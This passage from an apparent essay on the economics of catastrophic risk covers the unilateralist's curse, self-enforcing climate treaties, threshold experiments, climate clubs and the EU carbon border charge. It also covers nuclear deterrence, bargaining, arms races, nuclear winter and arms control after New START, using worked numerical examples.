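Free riding leads to too little action, but there could be too much geoengineering, because a single country may be able to go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is dangerous even if every country wants what is best for the world.

Suppose that N countries could each start the same project alone. Each estimates its value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful and each country has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them starts it is

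P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so p, the chance that a given country wrongly judges the project worthwhile, is about 16 percent. With five countries, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent. With 20, roughly the number that Bostrom and colleagues imagine being capable of geoengineering, it is 97 percent. The risk is this high even if the average estimate is quite accurate, because the most optimistic country can act alone and its decision affects everyone.

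Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real case. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. A developer who publishes a dangerous AI system or the recipe for a pathogen would be in a similar position, since nobody could undo the release.

The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which anyone able to act alone should become less willing to do so, enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by sharing evidence, deferring to the group, or acting only if their own estimate of a project's value is well above zero. In an example where projects' true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, the estimate should exceed 0.54 when two parties could act and 1 when four could.

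*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse applies to every kind of agent.

Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can avoid the unilateralist's curse even without talking to one another, so its practical importance depends on how often governments and companies reason that carefully. The curse is also weaker when everyone makes the same mistakes. If all 20 countries relied on a single climate model, adding more countries would hardly change the odds of a mistake.

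A rule that lets any country block a project reverses the bias, because the most pessimistic country then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Requiring unanimous consent would prevent reckless geoengineering but could also prevent a useful treaty.

### Why large treaties fall apart

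A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that each member prefers to stay in and comply with, even though no outside authority can compel it to. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) models such a treaty in three stages. Countries first decide whether to join, the members then choose the actions that are best for them as a group, and finally each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is self-enforcing if no country wants to change its actions or its decision about joining, and the members do not want to rewrite their obligations.

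In Barrett's model, a country that cuts its emissions by q receives

b · Q − c · q² / 2

where Q is the total cut by all countries, b is what each unit of it is worth to one country, and c determines how quickly the cost rises. A country acting alone cuts b/c. Each of k treaty members takes account of the benefit to all k, and so cuts k · b/c.

Suppose there are 20 identical countries and b and c are both 1.

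| Treaty members | Cut by each member | Total cut by all countries | Payoff to a member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | – | – |
| 3 | 3 | 26 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 60 | 91.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 200 | 361.5 |

Without a treaty, each country receives a net benefit of 19.5. A treaty among all 20 countries would make each about ten times better off, but it would not last. A country that left would reduce its own cut from 20 to 1 and save 199.5 in costs. The other 19 would each cut 19 instead of 20, so the total would fall by 38, and the country that left would lose only 38 in benefits.

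The other members could deter a country from leaving by threatening to abandon the treaty. But they would have no reason to carry out the threat, because their payoffs would fall from 181.5 to 19.5. In this model, the treaty stops losing members only when three remain. Those three raise the total cut from 20 to 26, compared with an ideal of 400.

The three-member limit comes from the formulas Barrett chose. Other formulas allow larger self-enforcing treaties, but in the cases Barrett cites, a treaty that includes every country survives only if it achieves little more than countries would achieve separately. Sandler adds that outsiders may respond to a treaty by doing less themselves. Real climate treaties have many more than three members, but they require less of each member. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own pledge, yet the United States has left it twice, most recently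 in January 2026.

### A threshold that everyone knows

In the example so far, every tonne of emissions does the same harm. Cooperation might be easier if everyone knew that emissions above a particular level would cause a catastrophe.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008) by putting students in groups of six and giving each €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Each player would keep €20 if all six paid €2 a round, compared with an expected €4 if nobody paid. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target.

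Barrett thinks the other groups failed mainly because the players could not communicate. If they could have agreed on a treaty, nobody would have gained by leaving it. Suppose all six had agreed to pay €20 each and the sixth player then withdrew. The other five could pay €84 between them, knowing that the sixth would do no worse by paying the missing €36 than by letting the group fail. The sixth would then keep €4 instead of €20.

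Later evidence supports this explanation. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) used a similar game but let players propose a group target before the first and sixth rounds. The proposals were not binding, but all ten groups with a known threshold succeeded.

Barrett's model shows how large the catastrophe has to be for this to work. In the 20-country example, the catastrophe makes each country lose an extra amount X unless together they cut 600, or 30 each. If the others each cut 30, a country that cuts only 1 saves 449.5 in costs and loses 29 in ordinary benefits, so it gains 420.5 before subtracting X.

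| Loss to each country, X | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | Avoiding the catastrophe costs more than it is worth |
| 50 to 420.5 | Avoiding it is worthwhile, but each country gains by leaving the work to others |
| Above 420.5 | Each country prefers to do its part if the others do theirs |

Above 420.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Doing almost nothing is still a Nash equilibrium, because no country can reach 600 alone, but a treaty can assure each country that the others will act. With these numbers, Barrett finds that a treaty fails completely in the middle range.

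### Free riding returns when the threshold is uncertain

Now suppose the loss is 1,000 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 700. The countries would do best to cut 700 in total, or 35 each, which would remove the danger. But a country that cut only 6 while the others cut 35 would save 594.5 in costs. It would lose 29 in ordinary benefits and create a 14.5 percent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 145. It would therefore gain 420.5 on average. Every country has the same reason to do less, and if all act on it, the total falls far below 500 and catastrophe is certain. If they had known the threshold was exactly 600, each would have kept its promise.

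Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If countries know where the threshold is and care about average losses, they can use the expected loss in place of X. In Barrett's model, whether the distribution of possible thresholds has thin or fat tails also makes little difference. The model excludes the unlimited losses of Weitzman's dismal theorem, which would lead each country to do all it could even if no other country helped.

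*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions on 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each student lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would leave owing money.

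Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. In half of the groups, the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contribution, but neither was binding.

| What players did not know | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average chips contributed by the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
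|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed more but contributed about half as much. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of those 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four.

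The payoffs explain the difference. With an uncertain threshold, each player would end up with €30 if the group bought all 200 chips. A player who bought none while the other nine bought their full share would have €40 and a 20 percent chance of losing €15, or €37 on average. With a known threshold of 150, a player who bought none would save €6 but lose €15.75.

When the threshold was uncertain, more than a third of players bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price, although the theory predicted that they would contribute nothing. People evidently cooperate somewhat when it costs little. But the players were students with equal shares and small sums at stake, whereas countries differ in wealth, exposure to harm and trust in one another. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty changes incentives, but it cannot show how strongly governments would respond.

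### Whether early warnings would help

Scientists may be able to detect signs that a tipping point is close, such as a system recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how precise such a warning would need to be. They used the same game with 500 students and varied the range of possible thresholds. Their model predicts that players will cooperate only if the range is no wider than

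X / (c_B − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips

where c_B is the price of the more expensive chips. The results changed sharply near that line. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups contributed enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of it. When it was between 140 and 160, every group failed.

In these games, players knew the range from the start. A real warning would arrive after years of uncertainty, when countries might already have stopped cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested the effect of a late warning in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people at an Australian university play Milinski's ten-round game with non-binding proposals and pledges, and told some groups halfway through that the range had narrowed.

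| Information about the threshold | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seemed to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each row, that difference could be due to luck. Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. A group would have been completely safe if each player had paid $22 instead of $20, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

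These results are discouraging for the climate, because the best way to locate a tipping point is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. Dannenberg and colleagues also found that groups contributed least, and most erratically, when they didn't even know the odds of each possible threshold. Of their treatments, this one most resembles the situation with AI. A treaty limiting the power of AI systems would be easiest to sustain if governments agreed on the level at which serious danger begins, but they have no reliable way to find it. Restraint on AI may be even harder to sustain because a country that holds back also gives up a possible advantage over its rivals.

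### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

If fear of catastrophe is not enough to keep countries in a treaty, its members can penalize those outside it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals and related products with non-members. Each new member made it more costly to stay out, and eventually every country joined. Barrett argues that these restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

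The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had no such penalty. According to Anomaly, its limits applied only to 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 others free to do nothing and gave the 38 little assurance that their own cuts would be enough.

Anomaly considers Barrett's explanation incomplete because companies also had fairly cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals but not for fossil fuels. A small penalty is enough to keep a country in a treaty if it would save little by leaving. The Montreal Protocol is therefore better evidence that trade restrictions can hold a treaty together when compliance is cheap than when it is expensive.

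Technical standards, like trade restrictions, can change the incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg mention the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, which relied on standards for oil tankers. The more countries adopt such a standard, the more each of the others gains by adopting it, so governments need less persuasion as membership grows.

### Climate clubs

William Nordhaus proposed a similar approach for carbon dioxide in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country would then weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the cost of losing trade.

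In the 20-country example, suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 5 and costs the member nothing. A country would still gain by leaving the full treaty, because leaving would be worth 161.5 before tariffs and the 19 tariffs would cost it 95. The club would shrink to 13 members. If each tariff cost an outsider 10, the total penalty would be 190, and all 20 countries would stay.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world and found that, without tariffs, no sizeable club was stable. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few percent were enough to attract most regions. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff could not sustain wide membership. This is a serious limitation, since the EPA's central estimate of the social cost of carbon is $190 a tonne.

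No group of countries has tried Nordhaus's proposal, so the evidence comes mostly from models. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour (2025) used a detailed model of world trade and found that a club with trade penalties could achieve a substantial part of the ideal cut in emissions, especially if several large economies founded it together. The Climate Club that Germany and other G7 countries launched in 2022 shares the name but has no tariffs, and works mainly on common standards for industry.

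Outsiders can also retaliate, which the example above ignores. In 2012 the EU tried to make foreign airlines pay for emissions from flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, the US Congress authorised the government to forbid American airlines from taking part, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to other continents. The threat of a penalty works only if members are willing to endure the resulting dispute.

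### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the closest thing to a club penalty now in force. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have to buy certificates for the carbon dioxide released in making these goods, priced in line with permits in the EU's emissions trading system. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in February 2027. Most companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year are exempt.

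The charge starts low because European factories still receive many of their permits free, which the EU is gradually withdrawing until 2034. Suppose that making a tonne of foreign steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that a European producer would have received free permits for 1.3 tonnes, and that a permit costs €80. In 2026 the EU withdraws 2.5 percent of the free permits, so the importer pays for 2 − (1.3 × 0.975), or 0.73 tonnes, at a cost of about €59. From 2034 the importer would pay for all 2 tonnes, or €160.

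Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid abroad from the EU's border charge. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce their own carbon prices, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells much of its steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create an emissions trading system. The border charge was probably one reason, though Turkey also has its own climate target.

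The incentive is much weaker than in Nordhaus's club. The charge depends on the emissions from a particular product, so a country with no climate policy pays nothing on its exports of clothing or software. The charge also misses most emissions from the country's cars, homes and power stations. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that carbon border taxes of this kind would hardly reduce world emissions even if every country adopted them. The EU's charge does protect European factories from competitors that pay nothing for their emissions, which helps the EU keep its own carbon price high.

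A similar club for AI would need something valuable to withhold from outsiders, such as advanced chips or access to the most capable models. This penalty would work best against countries that depend on the members' technology and worst against a rival that can make its own.

### What voters reward

These models assume that each government pursues its country's interests, but elections may give governments reason to do less. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

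The result fits Leigh's view that governments get little credit for prevention, but the study cannot show exactly why voters behaved this way. Preparedness budgets were small, which makes any effect on votes harder to detect. Floods and hurricanes happen often enough for voters to compare governments that prepared with those that did not, but voters cannot make this comparison for a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

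Weak political rewards make free riding worse. In the 20-country example, a government that got credit for only half of its country's benefit would cut emissions by 0.5 instead of 1 when acting alone. It would also have less reason to join a treaty. A trade penalty partly avoids this problem because exporters notice a tariff at once and can complain to their government before the next election.

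## Deterrence, bargaining and arms control in preventing nuclear war

A tariff can keep a country in a climate club if it costs more than the country would save by leaving. Nuclear-armed states think far more than trade is at stake in their disputes, and fear of retaliation is their main restraint. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to explain when threats of retaliation prevent a war and when they make one more likely. He started by observing that enemies can share an interest. Each wants to win the dispute, but both would rather lose it than fight a war that destroys them.

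### Why a secure second strike discourages attack

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Suppose an attacker values disarming its rival at 50 and suffering retaliation at −1,000. The attack is worthwhile only if it has more than a 95 percent chance of destroying every weapon that could strike back.

A secure second strike also makes fear less dangerous. Suppose a government wants peace but suspects that its rival is about to attack, which would mean a loss of 1,000. If its own first strike had a 90 percent chance of preventing retaliation, striking would bring an average loss of 55, so it would do better to strike if it thought an attack was more than 5.5 percent likely. If that chance were only 10 percent, the average loss from striking would be 895, and the government would wait unless it was almost 90 percent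 sure of an attack. Schelling compares the first situation to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

This reasoning can favour larger arsenals. In one of Schelling's examples, a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target.

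| Missiles the country has | Missiles an attacker needs to leave fewer than 100 | Attacking missiles per target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | More than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | 3 |

If each side has 200 missiles, a little cheating could make a first strike tempting, but if each has 800, an attacker would have to triple its force, which its rival would probably notice. The example leaves out the greater damage that larger arsenals would do if deterrence failed, so it is an argument against cutting vulnerable missiles to very low numbers, not for building as many as possible.

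Schelling thought that even an enemy's missile submarines are reassuring if nobody can find them, because the enemy then has no reason to fire early. The US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviet Union discovered a method first, but Schelling suggested that Americans should also hope no such method existed. Shulman and Thornley raise the possibility that most of the nuclear risk lies in the future, when new technology might cast doubt on whether retaliatory forces would survive.

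### Running a shared risk of war

A secure second-strike capability deters an all-out attack, but it makes nuclear threats over lesser stakes hard to believe. If both sides can retaliate, a government that starts a nuclear war over a distant territory brings about its own destruction. Schelling imagines a European country with a small nuclear force threatening to attack the Soviet Union unless it withdraws its troops from Hungary. The Soviet Union ignores the threat because the country cannot persuasively commit to carrying it out.

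Leaders can put pressure on an opponent by taking steps that might lead to war without anyone choosing it. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat, one of whom wants the other to row. Nobody believes a threat to drown them both, but rocking the boat is harder to ignore because it might capsize by accident. Moving troops or putting bombers on alert in a crisis similarly raises the risk that a false alarm or a local commander's mistake will start a war that neither government wants. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, and brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such threats.

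Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 50, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Each privately decides how much risk of war it will accept before giving in, and the crisis escalates until one side reaches its limit. If A's limit is 4 percent and B's is 2 percent, they run a 2 percent risk of war, which is an expected loss of 20 for each, and A gets the territory. If their limits are equal, they share it. The table lists A's result first.

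| | B's limit is 0% | B's limit is 2% | B's limit is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's limit is 0%** | 25, 25 | 0, 50 | 0, 50 |
| **A's limit is 2%** | 50, 0 | 5, 5 | −20, 30 |
| **A's limit is 4%** | 50, 0 | 30, −20 | −15, −15 |

If A is sure that B will go to 4 percent, A does best to give in at once, which ends the crisis without any risk. The same is true with the roles reversed. This gives two Nash equilibria, and each side prefers the one in which the other gives in. In a third equilibrium, neither side knows what the other will do, and each goes to 4 percent with a probability of 62.5 percent and otherwise gives in at once. Both go to 4 percent in 39 percent of crises, so the chance of war is about 1.6 percent per crisis, or 15 percent over ten. Each side's average result is 9.4, although each would get 25 by sharing the territory at the start.

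The risk has to be real for the threat to work. Schelling warns that a leader who only keeps the enemy guessing about a future decision will seem reluctant to act. The theory therefore depends on the belief that wars can start by accident, as a roundtable in RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes. The roundtable cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's caution about strategists who rely on abstractions. If governments can always stop in time, brinkmanship is only bluffing, but otherwise they may be taking more risk than they intend.

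### Why rational states might still fight

War destroys things that both sides could have divided between them. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a conventional war over it, and the war would cost each side 20. A can expect 40 from fighting and B can expect 20, so any agreement that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to find such an agreement.

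One reason bargaining can fail is private information. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that A is stronger than it looks and would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. A strong A would fight unless it got at least 70. If B offers 70, it avoids war but keeps only 30. If B offers 40, it keeps 60 when A is weak and loses 10 in a war when A is strong, for an average of 46. B therefore offers 40 and accepts a 20 percent chance of war. A strong A could announce its strength, but a weak A would make the same announcement to get a better offer.

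The other reason is that states cannot commit to keeping their promises. Suppose A is known to have a 60 percent chance of winning now, but B is building weapons that will reduce it to 10 percent. B would promise to leave A with 50, but once the weapons were ready it could take everything, because A would no longer gain by fighting. A may therefore attack now, while it can still expect 40 from fighting.

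Baliga and Sjöström (2013) find in *Bargaining and War* that the inability to commit is not always enough to cause a war. If both sides know the facts and side B can pay side A enough in advance, A will accept the money and stay at peace. War becomes likely when B cannot afford the payment, or when the concession would make A so strong that B could not resist later demands.

If each side has a secure nuclear force and war would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, both would prefer any division to certain war. Fearon's reasons for war then affect how much risk each side will run. Private information matters because neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, and the inability to commit matters most when one side fears that its second-strike force will soon become vulnerable.

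### How a small fear can start an arms race

Fear can lead to an arms race even if almost every government would prefer to avoid one. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives the result for one of them, A, where c is A's cost of building the weapon. The values 4 and 100 are illustrative.

| | B builds | B does not build |
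|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −c | 4 − c |
| **A does not build** | −100 | 0 |

Each government knows its own c but not the other's. Suppose c, which includes political costs and benefits as well as money, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. A government with a cost below 4 builds whether or not its rival does. The other 95 percent of possible governments would prefer that neither side build, but would build if they were sure that the other would.

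Now consider a government with a cost of 8. It knows there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is one of the aggressive governments, so its expected loss from not building is 5. Building would avoid that loss and bring an average gain of 3.8 over an unarmed rival, for a total benefit of 8.8. Every government with a cost below 8.8 therefore builds, which is 11 percent of the total. Governments with somewhat higher costs then face an 11 percent chance of an armed rival, so they build too. The share that builds rises in successive steps from 5 percent to 11, 18, 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. An arms race is certain, although both governments probably wanted to avoid it.

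The spread does not always go this far. In the model, a very small number of aggressive governments leads to a certain arms race only if

F(c) · d ≥ c for every possible c

where F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is below c, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, here 100. If low costs are rare, this condition fails. For example, if F(c) were (c/80)² instead of c/80, the spread could stop when only about 0.3 percent of governments built. The spread also stops if one government's preference for restraint is known to both, which is a reason to be open about military plans.

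Talks can help even though nobody can enforce what the governments say. In one equilibrium, governments with very low or fairly high costs of building weapons send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one. If both governments send hostile messages, both hold back, because each learns that the other is not among the most aggressive. If one sends a friendly message and the other a hostile one, both build. If both send friendly messages, only a government with very low costs builds. Governments in the middle are willing to sound hostile because they care most about knowing what the other will do. If aggressive governments are rare enough, talks reduce the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero.

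Historical examples support this result only loosely. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union were both sincere when they agreed to a test ban in 1963, whereas Hitler used a 1935 naval agreement with Britain to hide his plans. Their model assumes that most governments prefer mutual restraint. If each government would gain by building weapons regardless of what the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, talking would change nothing.

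### Nuclear winter as an externality

So far, each government has counted only its own losses, but soot from burning cities could also cause famine in countries outside the war. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled six wars that would put 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They found that more than 5 million tonnes would cause mass food shortages in almost every country, and that livestock and fishing could not make up for the lost crops.

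By one set of estimates, more than 2 billion people could die from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The United States and Russia have about 490 million people between them, so even if all of them died, they would account for only about a tenth of the deaths from a war between the two countries. If these estimates are right, few activities impose a larger share of their harm on outsiders.

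*Extinction of the human species* contrasts the estimates of Xia and colleagues with those of Jon Reisner's team, which simulated the fires from a regional war and predicted much less soot, spread less widely. If most of the smoke stayed low, rain would wash it out before it could cool the planet for long. Critics replied that the simulation included too little fuel to represent a dense city. Shulman and Thornley's forecast of billions of deaths already allows for some of this doubt, since Shulman expects fewer warheads, a lower chance of nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures than the most pessimistic estimates assume.

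A 2025 National Academies study did not settle the dispute. It considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, and left out radioactive fallout. It recommended that US agencies support a coordinated comparison of the competing models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the full range of outcomes. That would help with planning, but the extreme cases matter most for existential risk.

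Nuclear winter should make a first strike less attractive. In the earlier example, disarming a rival was worth 50. If the attacker lost more than 50 from a famine at home caused by its own bombs, the attack would be a mistake even if it destroyed every enemy weapon. Nuclear winter could also make brinkmanship less common. If each side would lose 2,000 in a war instead of 1,000, the chance of war in the table of risk limits would fall from 1.6 to about 0.6 percent per crisis.

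The prospect of nuclear winter could also weaken deterrence. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that a higher cost of conflict does not always make conflict less likely. When fighting is very costly, a government may be more willing to make a challenge because it expects its opponent to back down. A threat to retaliate is also less credible if retaliation would starve the retaliator's own survivors and allies. Fear of famine can deter only leaders who accept the science, and the present disagreement over it gives them an excuse not to. The prospect of nuclear winter probably strengthens deterrence against a large planned attack, but it does little to prevent a war that starts by mistake.

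### Buying safety

Countries that would suffer from a war between other countries could in principle pay to make it less likely. The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain freely and pay one another will agree on the outcome with the largest combined benefit. If a stock of uranium is worth $1 billion to its owner and keeping it creates $5 billion of expected harm for a neighbour, both gain if the neighbour buys it for any price in between.

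The United States made two large purchases of this kind after the Cold War. In 1991 Congress created the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. The programme spent roughly $400 million a year for two decades, or about $8 billion in total. By 2013 it had helped to deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads, at roughly $1 million each, and to destroy hundreds of missiles and their silos. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had also given up all the nuclear weapons they inherited. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme was worth its cost if it prevented 800 deaths on average, which is equivalent to lowering the chance that a stolen bomb would explode and kill 100,000 people by 0.8 percentage points.

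Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Russia earned roughly $17 billion, or about $850,000 per warhead. The fuel supplied around a tenth of American electricity during those years. Because the buyers needed fuel anyway, removing the weapons material cost taxpayers little.

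Paying for safety can backfire if it rewards whoever creates the danger. Baliga and Sjöström's 2013 paper includes a model in which a poor country can threaten a rich one. If the poor country has resources of 10, the rich one has 80, and a war would cost the poor country 5, the poor country puts everything into weapons. The rich one spends 20 on weapons and pays the poor one 15 to stay at peace. There is no war, but the two countries spend a third of their combined resources on arms. Nunn-Lugar and Megatons to Megawatts avoided most of this problem because they paid to remove existing weapons and uranium, which could be sold only once.

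These purchases were also possible because the sellers were short of money and had far more than they wanted to keep. Russia did not sell the weapons it relied on for deterrence, and it let the original Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013. Ukraine's experience may discourage other sellers. Ukraine gave up its warheads partly in return for Russia's 1994 promise to respect its borders, and Russia broke that promise in 2014 and 2022. Free riding also discourages buyers. Every country became safer when Russia diluted its uranium, but the United States arranged and financed most of the work.

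### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. The inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty had already lost much of its value as a source of information.

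Shortly after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, and that by August the two sides were not talking. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), an article by a Russian state broadcaster, reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva accused the United States of preparing to return stored warheads to service and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

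The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also set no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, as The Korea Times reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate, which may mean China's position is shifting.

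In Baliga and Sjöström's model of talks, a message is informative only if different kinds of government have reason to send different messages. Any government, peaceful or aggressive, could have signed the Shenzhen statement, so it is weak evidence of what the three governments will do. Accepting limits with inspections would be stronger evidence, because the limits would hinder a government planning a rapid build-up.

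A treaty among three states is harder to design than one between two. The United States and Russia could accept equal numbers of weapons. But if the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, while Russia insisted on matching the United States, both demands could be met only if China had no weapons.

The end of New START does not by itself make a first strike attractive, since each side would still have submarines the other cannot reliably find. The more immediate danger is an arms race that starts from uncertainty. Both countries can load stored warheads onto existing missiles fairly quickly, and each now has less information about whether the other is doing so.

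### Little data and imperfect leaders

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so these theories can't be tested against past failures, and decades of peace are only weak evidence that deterrence works. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 0.02 to 0.5 percent for the annual probability of nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, a 25-fold range.

Critics also doubt that leaders calculate as the models assume. Leaders differ in how they handle fear and risk, and during a crisis they may be tired, misinformed or more concerned about their own position than their country's. Several near misses depended on people far below them. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior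 officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed them data from an exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

Schelling anticipated part of this criticism. He accepted that a theory of rational conflict might be a caricature, and treated rational behaviour as a benchmark for studying what people actually do. His account of brinkmanship also assumes that governments are imperfect, because the threat comes from the chance that they will lose control. Petrov reasoned much as Schelling did when he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, since that would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.

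This reply defends some of the theory's advice better than the rest. A secure second strike is useful even if leaders are frightened and warning systems fail, because a government that can retaliate later has time to check an alarm. Brinkmanship, by contrast, requires leaders to judge small risks accurately. If the two governments in the earlier example believed they were running a 4 percent risk when it was really 12 percent, they would behave the same way, but the chance of war would be 4.7 percent per crisis instead of 1.6 percent. They could not discover the error from the crises they survived.

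## Races to build advanced AI

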